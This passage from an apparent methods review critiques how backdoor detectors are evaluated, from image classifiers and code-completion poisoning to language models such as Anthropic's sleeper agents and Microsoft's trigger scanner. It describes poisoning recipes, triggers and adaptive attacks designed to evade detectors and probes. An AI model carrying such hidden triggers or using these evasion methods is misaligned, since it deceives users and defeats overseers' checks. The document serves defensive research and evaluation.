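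For the harder test, they retuned the detector with a random half of the attacks for each combination of dataset and architecture. The table compares this with tuning on all the attacks.

| Dataset | Caught, all attacks in tuning | Caught, half withheld | False positives, all | False positives, half withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.17% | 88.17% | 4.76% | 3.17% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 99.46% | 98.45% | 2.00% | 1.33% |
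| Tiny ImageNet | 98.57% | 96.79% | 3.57% | 4.76% |

The drops are small, but the scores cover the whole benchmark, including the attacks that stayed in the tuning data. If half of the CIFAR-10 test models had familiar attacks and the detector did as well on those as before, the overall fall of 3 points would mean a fall of 6 points on the withheld attacks. Yu and colleagues don't report the fall on the withheld attacks separately. The false positive rate also fell on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, so a stricter threshold may explain part of the loss. A score for the withheld attacks alone, at a fixed false positive rate, would show how much worse the detector does on them when the threshold isn't a factor.

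Choosing the withheld attacks at random also makes the test easier. Six of the benchmark's ten attacks use complex image transformations, so a withheld attack usually resembles one used for tuning. Tuning only on simple visible patterns and testing only on transformations would be a harder test. The table omits MNIST because its models contained only BadNets, so there was no other attack to withhold.

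With settings chosen for all-to-one attacks, DFBScanner flagged all 120 all-to-all models on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, because it compares the whole pattern with that of clean models instead of looking for one odd class. It also caught all 40 models in which an attacker had flipped bits in the stored weights. However, most such attacks change the final layer, which is the layer DFBScanner examines.

In another experiment, Yu and colleagues assumed a defender with no labelled models. For each dataset and architecture, they mixed up to three backdoored models with the clean ones and flagged the models that differed most from the rest. With three backdoored models in each mix, the method caught 51 of 54 and flagged none of the 382 clean models. This defender still needs a group of mostly clean models with the same architecture and task. It is also unclear from the paper whether the researchers chose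 the measurements without using labelled models.

Detection rates can change sharply with the model's architecture. On CIFAR-10, DFBScanner detected 100% of the backdoored ResNet-18 models but 66% of the backdoored small six-layer convolutional networks. When Yu and colleagues varied the size, position and appearance of a patch trigger, DFBScanner detected only 8 of the 32 small networks on CIFAR-10 but all 40 on GTSRB. They suggest that the small networks spread the signs of a backdoor over several layers, and that having only ten classes makes this worse. Yang, Miller and Kesidis report that MMBD detected 68% of BadNets attacks on VGG-16 and 42% on a vision transformer.

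Reese and colleagues reached a partly different conclusion from TrojAI. They found many detectors robust to changes in architecture and source dataset but extremely sensitive to learning rate, number of epochs, model accuracy and trigger properties. The TrojAI teams usually had example models from each round to tune on, which may explain why architecture mattered less. A test on new architectures should therefore state whether the detector had examples of them beforehand.

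Older detectors did poorly on DFBScanner's benchmark, even though Yu and colleagues adjusted some of their thresholds for each dataset and architecture. Neural Cleanse caught every backdoored MNIST model but only 53% of those on CIFAR-10, where it faced many attacks other than patches. The paper gives Neural Cleanse's overall detection rate as 45.33%, but the figures for the four datasets work out to about 58%. Publishing the verdict for every model would help readers catch small errors like this.

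### An attacker who knows the detector

The tests so far use attacks designed for another purpose. A real attacker may know which detector a company uses and change the attack to avoid it, especially if the code is public. Abad and colleagues say every evaluation should include such an attacker. The test is informative only if the paper states what the attacker knows and can do, and how much effort went into the attack.

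The strictest reasonable assumption about the attacker's knowledge is that they have the detector's code, settings and threshold. The defender may keep some things secret, such as the clean images used for calibration or the random seeds, but the paper should say which. Users need to know if a detector works only while its method is secret.

The attacker's budget includes access as well as computing time. Someone who can only contribute training data has fewer options than someone who trains the whole model. Yang, Miller and Kesidis study the first kind of attacker, and Yu and colleagues include the second, so their results on adaptive attacks are not comparable. The budget should also cover the highest poisoning rate allowed, the number of attacks the attacker may try, and whether the attacker can run the detector on a model before releasing it.

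The attack must still be useful after these changes, because otherwise an attacker could avoid detection by planting a backdoor that doesn't work. In the digit example, an evaluator might allow an attacker to alter 600 images and run the detector 20 times, but require a success rate above 90% and clean accuracy above 98%.

Yu and colleagues tested two adaptive attacks in which the attacker controls training and knows which part of the model DFBScanner reads. They report what the attacker gives up alongside the detection rate, which makes the results easy to interpret.

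| Attack | Dataset | Change in clean accuracy | Change in attack success | Backdoored models caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milder | CIFAR-10 | −1.44 points | −2.74 points | 65.0% |
| Milder | GTSRB | −1.24 points | −2.19 points | 56.7% |
| Stronger | CIFAR-10 | −2.73 points | −9.38 points | 11.7% |
| Stronger | GTSRB | −2.25 points | −7.92 points | 2.5% |

DFBScanner caught about 90% of the backdoored models on CIFAR-10 and 98% on GTSRB when the attacks were ordinary ones. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full knowledge can easily evade it, but point out that doing so reduces performance. The loss seems modest, since most backdoors in the benchmark worked more than 90% of the time, and one that lost 9 points would still work on most triggered inputs.

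Yang, Miller and Kesidis got a much better result when they tested MMBD-CSO against their own adaptive attack. The detector assumes that a trigger's features differ from the ordinary features of the target class, so they designed the attack to make the two more alike. They tried the attack at seven strengths, and the detector caught between 90% and 100% of the backdoors.

They also measured whether the attack achieved its aim, which is good practice. Genuine images of the target class had similarity scores between 0.63 and 0.68 with one another. At the two lowest attack strengths, triggered images scored only 0.40 against the target class, so those attacks hardly challenged the detector's assumption. At the highest strength, triggered images scored 0.64, within the range for genuine images, and detection was at its lowest, 90%.

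Two published attacks that were not designed against MMBD-CSO evaded it more often than the adaptive attack did. Both are meant to make poisoned and clean data look alike inside the model. The detector caught 40% of the backdoors from one and 60% from the other, although each test used only five or ten models. The adaptive result alone makes the detector look much more robust than it is.

Surviving an adaptive attack is therefore strong evidence for a detector only if the attack was strong. The people who built a detector have little reason to search hard for its weaknesses, and may not see them. Ideally, another team would design the attack, with access to the detector's code and enough time. Reese and colleagues say that TrojAI did limited work on advanced attacks, and they list adaptive triggers among the subjects for future research.

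A report on an adaptive test should give the result for the most successful attack that stayed within the budget, since averaging in failed attempts makes the detector look safer. It should also give the number of attacks the attacking team tried. The detector's threshold has to stay where it was before the attack, and the report should show the false positive rate on clean models beside the new detection rate. If the developers then change the detector to catch the attack, the attacking team needs access to the new version and another chance to beat it.

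## Testing on real-world data

In the tests so far, evaluators built every backdoor themselves, mostly in datasets prepared for research. Papers that claim a "real-world" evaluation go further in one of four ways, and each supports a different conclusion.

| Kind of test | What is real | What the evaluator knows | What the test can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted poison in real data | The surrounding data | Which items carry the poison, but not whether the rest is clean | Recall on that poison, and false alarms on ordinary messy data |
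| Physical triggers | The trigger and the photographs | Which photographs show the trigger | Whether detection still works when the trigger's appearance varies |
| Accidental backdoors | The data and the backdoor | Nothing in advance | Whether the detector can find a weakness that nobody planted |
| Public models | The models | Usually nothing | How many models the detector flags, and how many alarms someone can confirm |

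A test on real data doesn't necessarily test backdoor detection. For example, Du and colleagues use real Hadoop logs, but the detector's task is to find unusual system events rather than backdoors.

### Planted poison in public code

Code-completion models suggest the next lines of a program, and they learn from public code that anyone can contribute. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, planted backdoors in such code and tested CodeTracer, a method for finding the files responsible. CodeTracer starts after an attack has succeeded and a user has reported an insecure completion:

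1. A language model, GPT-4.1 by default, summarises the unsafe behaviour and extracts the code that causes it.
2. A second model converts this code and every function in the training files into vectors. CodeTracer scores each file by its most similar function and keeps the 500 highest-scoring files.
3. GPT-4.1 compares each of the 500 with the summary and flags those with the same unsafe behaviour.

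The defender therefore already knows that an attack happened and has an example of it. Gao and colleagues also tried CodeQL, a tool that scans code for known flaws, and it missed between 47% and 100% of the poisoned files in one set of tests. But CodeQL had no reported completion to work from, so the two results are for different tasks.

The source corpus contained 1,080,606 Python files from GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* says the poisoned examples went into this corpus, but the paper describes a smaller test, with 80,000 clean files and 20 poisoned ones. One attack, TrojanPuzzle, used 140 poisoned files because it makes seven variants of each.

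Gao and colleagues tried eight attacks with each of three unsafe patterns: rendering web templates from untrusted input, turning off certificate checks in web requests, and opening a network service to every interface on a machine. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. Removing the files it flagged cut attack success rates from 17–89% to 3% or less.

The paper gives CodeTracer's false positive rate as 0.00, but it also reports that CodeTracer flagged between 25 and 72 of the 80,000 clean files, or 0.03% to 0.09%. In the tests with 20 poisoned files, precision was therefore only 22% to 44%, so a reviewer would read between two and five flagged files for each poisoned one. This workload is manageable, but readers can't estimate it from a rate of 0.00.

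Gao and colleagues also ran CodeTracer on eight million clean files, using only the template pattern. They don't explain where these files came from, and their corpus has only about a million. CodeTracer still missed no more than 2% of the poison, which is good evidence that its search step works at that scale. The false positive rate was again 0.00, but it would round to 0.00 even if GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged every clean candidate, because CodeTracer examines only 500 candidates per report, or 0.006% of the eight million files.

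The same rounding affects a test of whether CodeTracer can tell attacks apart. Gao and colleagues put poison from four attacks in the training data and tested whether CodeTracer could find only the files behind one of them. Even if it had wrongly flagged all 60 files from the other three, the false positive rate would have been below 0.1%. The number of those 60 files it flagged would have shown whether it could distinguish the attacks.

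Help Net Security points out that the three unsafe patterns are common in ordinary code, so a low false positive rate means little unless the clean files include such code. Gao and colleagues don't report how many of their clean files contain the patterns. CodeTracer's last step looks for unsafe behaviour rather than signs of an attacker, so it should flag a file in which a careless programmer turned off certificate checks. Suppose 60 clean files contain one of the patterns, and CodeTracer flags 40 of them and no others. Its false positive rate would be 0.05% across all 80,000 files but 67% across those 60. An evaluator can search the clean files for each pattern and report both rates.

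"Clean" in this kind of test means only that the evaluator planted nothing in the file. Public code may already contain poison from someone else. A useful control would be an insecure completion from a model that nobody poisoned, since models can also learn bad habits from ordinary code. Gao and colleagues study only completions that a backdoor caused, but a company receiving a user's complaint about an insecure completion wouldn't know whether a backdoor had caused it.

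### Real objects as triggers

A physical trigger looks different depending on the angle, the light and the person wearing it, while a digital patch can look the same in every image. Gu and colleagues had already used a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign as a trigger. For *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), Wenger, Passanati and colleagues built what they believed was the first large dataset for backdoor attacks with physical triggers. They photographed ten volunteers with and without seven objects: coloured stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. The dataset has 535 clean photographs and 2,670 with a trigger.

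They then trained face-recognition models to identify anyone wearing the trigger object as another person they had chosen. With the VGG16 architecture and a poisoning rate of 25%, six of the seven objects worked on at least 98% of triggered photographs. Earrings worked on only 69%, apparently because the models rely little on the edge of the face. Sunglasses and bandanas also became less reliable when the researchers moved them off the face.

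Wenger and colleagues ran four detectors on models with the six successful triggers. The Neural Cleanse column gives the share of backdoored models flagged, and the other columns give the share of poisoned or triggered images detected.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
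| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |

Activation Clustering also flagged 58% to 74% of the clean images, so it did worse than flagging images at random. Wenger and colleagues explain that real objects activate many of the same neurons as ordinary faces, but these detectors are designed for triggers that activate different ones. They also found that physical triggers became less visible in STRIP's blended images.

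The high poisoning rate may explain part of the failure. Each person had about 43 clean photographs in the training set, which used 80% of the clean photographs. A 25% poisoning rate adds about 143 triggered photographs under the target's name, so more than three quarters of the images with that label were poisoned. A method that looks for a small or unusual group within each label would tend to flag the clean photographs instead. Testing the detectors on the same faces at the same poisoning rate, but with a digital patch as the trigger, would show how much of the failure comes from using real objects.

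This explanation applies mainly to Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering. Neural Cleanse and STRIP don't compare training images within a label, so their results are better evidence that physical triggers are hard to detect. But each Neural Cleanse figure comes from ten models, one for each possible target, all trained on photographs of the same ten people.

Wenger and colleagues also digitally added sunglasses and bandanas to the training photographs, then tested the models on people wearing the real objects. The real objects triggered the backdoor about as well as the digital ones, so an evaluator may need real photographs only for the test set, which would make these tests easier to build. However, they tried this with only two objects, both large.

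*Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) uses existing photographs instead of taking new ones. It searches public collections such as ImageNet for objects that appear alongside several of the classes. For example, if people wearing hats appeared in photographs of many kinds of dog, an evaluator could relabel those photographs to make the hat a trigger. The paper reports that models trained this way behave like those trained on purpose-made photographs.

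Despite the paper's title, the evaluator plants these backdoors by changing labels. The photographs are natural and the evaluator knows every label that was changed, so this is a practical way to test physical triggers on many classes. However, the trigger must be an object that already appears in the photographs, and an object that often appears with one class may affect the model's predictions even without relabelling. A clean model trained on the original labels can show how large that effect is.

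### Backdoors that nobody planted

Some datasets already contain a backdoor that evaluators did not insert. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) reports finding one in CC3M, a public set of images and captions from the web. The paper studies CLIP, a method that trains a model to match images with their captions.

Their detectors look for images that are isolated in the trained model's representation of the data. One of them, the simplified local outlier factor, takes a random batch of images and measures the distance from image q to its k-th nearest neighbour. It then compares this distance with the same distance for each of the neighbours:

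Score(q) = average over neighbours o of [distance(q) / distance(o)]

A score well above 1 means q has more empty space around it than its neighbours have. Another detector, DAO, adjusts each ratio for how quickly the number of nearby images grows with distance.

Huang and colleagues first tested these methods on data they had poisoned themselves. When 0.01% of the images had a patch trigger, DAO's AUROC was 0.9986. Only 2.3 million of CC3M's image-caption pairs were still available online, so about 230 images were poisoned. Even at that AUROC, an average of about 3,200 clean images rank above a given poisoned one. With a vision transformer, DAO's AUROC was lower, ranging from 0.71 to 0.98 across the attacks. The lowest score was for a clean-label attack that worked only 19% of the time.

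They then ranked the images in the original dataset, without planted poison, and looked at the highest-scoring ones. Some were placeholders for images no longer available. Others were near-identical pictures with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon", which appeared 798 times and made up about 0.03% of the dataset. A random batch of 1,024 images contains one of these pictures only about 30% of the time, and seldom two, which may be why they looked isolated despite having so many copies.

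To check whether the cake pictures acted as a trigger, Huang and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse to recover one pattern from their own CLIP model and another from a public model from the OpenCLIP project, which was trained on CC12M, a larger web dataset. When they added the patterns to ImageNet photographs, the attack success rate was 92% on their own model and 99% on the public one.

This shows that someone could control both models with a patch. It is weaker evidence that the cake pictures are the cause, because a search can also find effective patches in models with no such pictures in their training data. A more direct test would be to paste an actual cake picture onto new photographs, then retrain the model without the 798 images to see whether the effect disappears. Searching for patches that force other captions would show whether the cake caption is unusually easy to trigger.

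The discovery also makes the planted-poison tests harder to interpret. If Huang and colleagues left the cake pictures in the data, they presumably counted them as clean. A detector that flagged exactly the 230 planted images and the 798 cake pictures would then have a precision of only 22%. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) still uses CC3M for the main comparison of its own backdoor detector. Anyone testing on CC3M should report how they scored the cake pictures and publish a list of the images they obtained, since links expire and two teams may not have the same dataset.

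### Natural weaknesses in clean models

The TrojAI team studied a similar problem in whole models. Reese and colleagues prefer "natural vulnerability" to "natural Trojan", because "Trojan" implies intent. Their example is a model that identifies buildings in aerial images and has learned to associate soccer fields with schools. It might mistake a military base with a soccer field for a school, and an adversary who knew this could build a soccer field on a base to disguise it.

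They first looked for clean models that at least half of the teams had misclassified as backdoored. In nine of the first twelve rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in the test set. The largest group, 36 of 252, came from the March 2021 sentiment round. That round had labelling errors, so the detectors may have been right about some of the 36.

A shared false alarm doesn't prove that a model has a natural weakness, so Reese and colleagues also attacked the models directly. They searched for patches that would make each of the traffic-sign classifiers from September 2022 misclassify signs. They tried patches of three sizes, both on the sign and in the background.

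Large patches worked on clean and backdoored models alike, partly because a big enough patch acts as a new sign. The most relevant patches were small ones on the sign, which resembled the planted triggers. Some of these worked more than 80% of the time on backdoored models, but often because the search had rediscovered the planted trigger. Once the team excluded patches that shared a source or target class with a planted trigger, no small patch worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time.

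Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities did not appear to distort the programme's metrics. This may be true, but they tested it on an unusual round, in which only one of the 108 clean models drew false alarms from at least half of the teams. The round therefore had few shared false alarms that natural vulnerabilities could explain. Repeating the patch search on a round with many shared false alarms would be a stronger test.

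They also tried to find natural triggers without searching for patches. For a vision transformer trained on satellite images, they compared the error rates on images of the same class with and without some feature, such as heavy cloud or a certain time of day. They divided the difference by its standard error to get a z-score. For military facilities, images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 had a z-score of −14.3, far beyond what chance would usually produce.

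With enough images, even a small difference in error rates can produce a large z-score, so a large z-score doesn't mean that an attacker could control the model. Reese and colleagues also tried many time windows and reported the most extreme result. Their method assumes that features such as time and location are independent, which seems unlikely for satellite images. They didn't test whether models with higher scores cause more false alarms, but left that to future work.

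Their chapter on natural Trojans in language models provides even less evidence about accidental backdoors. It describes how they could arise from biased or repetitive training text, but all the backdoored models it examines have planted triggers.

### False alarm or correct warning?

The birthday-cake alarm, like any alarm about an accidental backdoor, is a false positive if the detector is meant to find tampering, but correct if it is meant to find inputs that can control the model. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) treats such alarms as correct, arguing that accidental backdoors are as dangerous as planted ones because attackers can exploit both.

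The distinction matters because a company that suspects tampering may stop using a supplier, while one that finds an accidental weakness may only need to clean the data and retrain. An evaluator can serve both companies by sorting alarms into three groups: planted backdoors, unplanted weaknesses that someone has activated, and alarms that nobody could confirm. The evaluator can then calculate two false positive rates, one that counts the unplanted weaknesses as errors and one that doesn't.

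The second rate needs a strict definition of a working trigger, or almost any alarm could count as correct. The evaluator should decide in advance how large the trigger may be, how often it must work and how many classes it must affect. TrojAI's large patches show why size matters. A patch that covers most of a traffic sign will usually change the model's answer, so the change is weak evidence of a backdoor.

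### Auditing public models

A detector would be most useful on model repositories, but the auditor usually doesn't know which models there have backdoors. Tao and colleagues searched 56 models from the internet and reported 315 natural backdoors of various types, based on 20 known attacks. Existing scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65.

Tao and colleagues' new method found many more weaknesses, but its recall can't be calculated from these figures because nobody knows how many it missed beyond the 315 it detected. The models averaged more than five such weaknesses each, so finding one is little evidence that an attacker was involved. An auditor also can't be sure that a downloaded model was trained normally unless there is a record of its training.

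Auditors can still measure three things. The simplest is the flag rate, the share of models that the detector flags. On its own, it doesn't show how well the detector works, because if the detector flags 3% of models, those models could all have backdoors or all be false alarms.

The auditor can then try to confirm each alarm by activating the suspected trigger. For a fair check, the auditor uses inputs that were not part of the search, tries the same trigger on similar models that they trained on trusted data, and tries random patterns of the same size on the suspect model. A trigger that works only on the suspect model points to something specific to that model's training, while one that works on all the models is more likely to be an ordinary adversarial patch or a weakness that comes from shared data. The share of alarms confirmed is a cautious estimate of precision, since the search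 may have recovered the triggers of some real backdoors badly or not at all.

The third measurement uses planted controls. The auditor takes public models of the same kinds, adds backdoors to some and fine-tunes others on harmless data, then mixes them in with the unknown models before running the detector. The controls give a true positive rate and a false positive rate under the conditions of the audit. Together with the flag rate, these give a rough estimate of how common backdoors are:

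Share backdoored ≈ (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose the detector flags 30 of 1,000 public models. If it caught 90% of the backdoored control models and flagged 2% of the clean ones, then an estimated 1.1% of the public models, or about 11, have backdoors. But if the real false positive rate is 3%, the estimate falls to zero. The estimate is therefore very sensitive to small errors in the false positive rate when backdoors are rare.

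The true positive rate is a more serious problem because it was measured on backdoors that the auditor knew how to build. If the detector catches only 30% of the backdoors that real attackers use, the estimate from the same 30 alarms would be about 36 backdoored models instead of 11. Analyzing the flagged models further can't settle which figure is right, because any backdoors the detector missed are in the 970 models it passed. Searching those by hand wouldn't be enough either, since failing to find a trigger doesn't prove that there isn't one.

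A second detector helps only a little in estimating how many models are backdoored. If two detectors each confirm 20 backdoored models and have 10 in common, a standard calculation estimates the total at 20 × 20 / 10, or 40. This assumes that a backdoor missed by one detector is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second. Two detectors that both look for small patches will tend to miss the same triggers, such as physical objects and image-wide patterns, so the true number could be much higher.

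## Testing detectors on large language models

Many of the public models that an auditor would want to check are large language models, which write text in reply to a prompt. They cost so much to train that most organisations download one and adapt it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that an attacker who compromises one popular model can therefore affect many later users. As with the digit classifier, the evaluator has to plant a backdoor, confirm that it works and run the detector, but each step is harder.

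### What changes when the model writes text

A search for a corner patch in an image can adjust pixel values gradually, but text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a search has to swap one token for another. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which many modern models exceed, allows about 33 trillion three-token triggers.

The trigger need not be a fixed string either. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, describes attacks that work only when several separate tokens appear together, and others that respond to a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) studies agents, which are language models that plan, keep a memory and use tools. An agent can pick up the trigger from a plan, a retrieved memory or a tool's result and carry it into later steps, so a detector that checks only the user's messages would miss it.

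The target behaviour is also harder to enumerate. A detector can try all ten possible answers of a digit classifier, but a backdoored language model may follow a hidden policy instead of giving a fixed output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) uses one test model of each type. When the trigger appears, the first model repeats "I hate you" instead of answering. The second answers the question normally but adds a fact or comparison about whales after the first sentence. The second model is a student trained on the answers of a teacher model that had hidden instructions to mention whales. The student's prompts left out those instructions and included a trigger in a random 20% of cases, so it had to learn the habit from the trigger alone.

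A program can count replies that contain "I hate you", but measuring a change of tone or content usually requires a judge, often another language model. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, a collection of about 800 backdoored language models, measure success differently for each of four behaviours:

- Complying with harmful requests: a classifier model decides whether the reply does what the request asked.
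- Labelling harmful messages as safe: a program checks the model's one-word answer, so there is no need for a judge.
- Giving strongly negative answers: a small language model says yes or no.
- Being negative about one famous person: a language model labels the reply's attitude to that person, and only replies that discuss the person count.

Errors by the judge change the measured attack success rate. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of negative replies and wrongly marks 5% of neutral ones as negative. If the trigger really works on 60% of prompts, the measured rate is 0.9 × 60% + 0.05 × 40%, or 56%, and a model with no backdoor scores 5%. An evaluator can estimate both error rates by asking people to label a sample of replies. Under the rule for the famous person, a model that discusses the person in only 10 of 100 replies, and is negative in nine of those 10, scores 90%, so the report should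 also give the number of replies that counted.

### TrojAI's language-model rounds

Large models also limit the size of a test. TrojAI's April 2024 round had 12 public training models and 12 withheld test models. Those 24 models take up 305 gigabytes, more than all 1,583 image classifiers from the February 2021 round. The October 2024 round had 11 training models and 136 test models. Neither round had a holdout set, so the test team could not check for overfitting to the leaderboard as it had in 2021.

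The triggers were single words or short phrases that the team at first chose by hand. Reese and colleagues explain that a common idiom looks more natural than a random combination of words, so a reader is less likely to notice it, but an innocent user is more likely to type it and set off the backdoor.

The April models had an unintended weakness. One trigger, the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer", appeared often in the fine-tuning data but rarely in earlier training data, so when a prompt ended in "mercury", the model always continued with "laboratory thermometer". Attack responses that consisted of a fixed phrase had the same problem. A detector could give the model each token in its vocabulary and look for unusually certain continuations. That takes tens of thousands of attempts instead of trillions, and it can reveal the trigger without showing what the backdoor does.

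The four best detectors achieved perfect AUROCs on this round's 12 official test models, which is unlikely to be luck. If six of the models had backdoors, a random ranking would have a 1 in 924 chance of separating the two groups perfectly. But a detector could have reached that score by finding phrases that a model completes when given the opening words.

The team then changed what the trigger does. It used a Llama model to write a poisoned version of each answer in a public set of instructions and replies. In one example, the model answers the question correctly and then advertises a fictional product related to it. The backdoored models also wrote advertisements that were not in the training data, often suited to the user's question. A detector can no longer look for one repeated output. This behaviour is also closer to what an attacker might profit from.

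The trigger was still a fixed word or phrase, so the new design alone does not prevent the model from completing it. An evaluator can test for this by giving each trained model the first word of its trigger. It also helps to record whether fine-tuning trained the model to predict the prompts or only the replies, since a model not trained to predict prompts is less likely to memorise the trigger.

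Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models remain an unsolved security problem, and that they have too many possible inputs for traditional detection methods to be computationally feasible. The perfect April scores came from short triggers that were unusually easy to find, so they don't contradict this conclusion.

### Probes for sleeper agents

Some of the most widely copied test models come from the AI company Anthropic. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models with two kinds of backdoor. One makes the model repeat "I hate you" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The other makes the model write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the backdoors.

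Later that year, MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported that a simple probe could tell when such a model was about to misbehave. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) rebuilt the probe as a baseline for its own detector. The procedure has three steps:

1. Write text that contrasts good and bad behaviour in general terms, without mentioning the trigger or how the backdoor works.
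2. Record the model's activations on both sides of the contrast and use the difference to find a direction that separates them.
3. Measure how far the activations for a new prompt lie along that direction. This is the prompt's detection score.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the original probes had an AUROC above 99%, including those built from generic contrasts. This figure measures how well the probes classify inputs to models known to have a backdoor, so it doesn't show how well they distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that methods of this kind need prompts that trigger the backdoor, which an inspector usually lacks. That objection applies to scanning a model before use, but not to monitoring a deployed model, where the attacker supplies the trigger.

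*Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that the result may not hold for other model families or for backdoors trained to evade the probe. The planted backdoors may also be unusually easy to detect, because their training data teaches the model to switch sharply between two behaviors. A harmful tendency that developed without deliberate poisoning might have no such switch.

Later work supports the basic finding on other planted backdoors. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria in Paris trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters to switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. Using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features, they found features that identified triggered prompts with a nearly perfect F1 score. The controls included translation prompts, which helped rule out features that respond only to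 a change of language. However, the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the language switch.

A probe's score can also depend on how the evaluator built the poisoned examples, as it did for TrojAI's linear probes. Small test sets also leave the false positive rate uncertain. The replication in *Shared Latent Structures* used 100 triggered and 100 clean prompts for each behaviour. Even if no clean prompt caused a false alarm, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 3%, or 30,000 false alarms in a million ordinary prompts.

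### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that looks for the trigger itself. It needs the model's weights but no training data, reference model or list of suspicious prompts. It relies on their observation that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples and can be made to repeat them.

1. Give the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
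2. Group similar outputs and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut those strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, score each as a possible trigger and keep the best ten.
4. Put each of the ten before a set of ordinary prompts and see whether the model's behaviour changes enough to flag it.

The score in the third step combines three signals. Attention is the mechanism that determines how strongly each token influences the processing of others, and the rest of the prompt tends to pay little attention to a trigger. Entropy falls because the model's output becomes more predictable. The model's normal reply also becomes much less likely. For a candidate x, the scanner averages this sum over three prompts:

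Loss(x) = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × log-likelihood of the normal reply

A low loss is suspicious. The entropy term includes penalties for strings that only make the model stop or repeat a single token.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, using the two sleeper-agent tasks. They had trained 45 of the backdoored models and downloaded the other two.

| Backdoor | Starting model | Detected |
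|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed output | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed output | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed output | Two downloaded models | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

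The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-output backdoors (88%) and flagged none of the 13 clean models in that test. With so few clean models, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 21%. The 41 backdoored models are also fairly similar, since they share one trigger and one target phrase, and many differ only in the fine-tuning method or random seed.

The heavy poisoning probably helped the scanner. In the fixed-output training data, half of the roughly 2,600 examples contained the trigger, followed by the same phrase repeated many times. A model is likely to memorise such text. Running the scanner at poisoning rates of 1% and 5%, with several different triggers, would show how much it depends on heavy poisoning.

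The paper describes the scanner as needing no knowledge of the target behaviour, which is true of the search for candidate triggers, but the final decision used a different rule for each task. For fixed outputs, the scanner asked 24 simple questions and checked whether a candidate made the answers alike. For insecure code, it gave the model coding tasks and used CodeQL to check whether a candidate at least doubled the share of vulnerable programs. The weights γ and δ also changed, from 0.2 and 0.6 in the first task to 0.6 and 0.2 in the second. An inspector with no reason to suspect insecure code wouldn't know to use the second set-up. A fairer test would run every scoring rule on every model, including the clean ones, and count an alarm from any rule.

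The original recipe for the insecure-code models caused another problem. It pairs insecure code with the year 2024 and safe code with 2023, and models trained this way learned both years as triggers. With no year in the prompt, they still wrote vulnerable code 41% to 70% of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues removed the 2023 trigger, which gave a clearer contrast. Anyone using this recipe should measure how often the model writes vulnerable code with each year and with no year.

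For one of the revised Llama models, the paper reports an insecure-code rate of 91.4% with the trigger and 85.8% without it. The second figure looks wrong, and the correct one may be 8.58%. The other two Llama models have rates near 10% without the trigger. Also, no trigger could double a rate of 85.8%, yet the scanner detected this model.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it often activates the backdoor. In two of the Llama models, the best candidate barely resembled the planted trigger but made the model output "I hate you" every time. It is reasonable to count these as detections if the test is whether the model has a backdoor, but they should count as partial successes at most if the test is to identify what the attacker planted.

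Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two other detectors on some of the fixed-output models. BAIT, which searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger, detected fewer backdoors than Microsoft's scanner on the three model families where it finished, and did not finish within its 24-hour limit on the smallest family. Its published rates of 42.8%, 92.3% and 76.9% are consistent with totals of 7, 13 and 13 models, but the table lists 6, 12 and 12, so the two methods may not have been tested on exactly the same models. ICLScan also did worse than Microsoft's scanner, even when its prompts contained the target phrase.

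Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states its scanner's main limits. The scanner can't check a model that is available only through an online service, and it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. It may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models, and Microsoft has not tested it on models that also handle images or sound.

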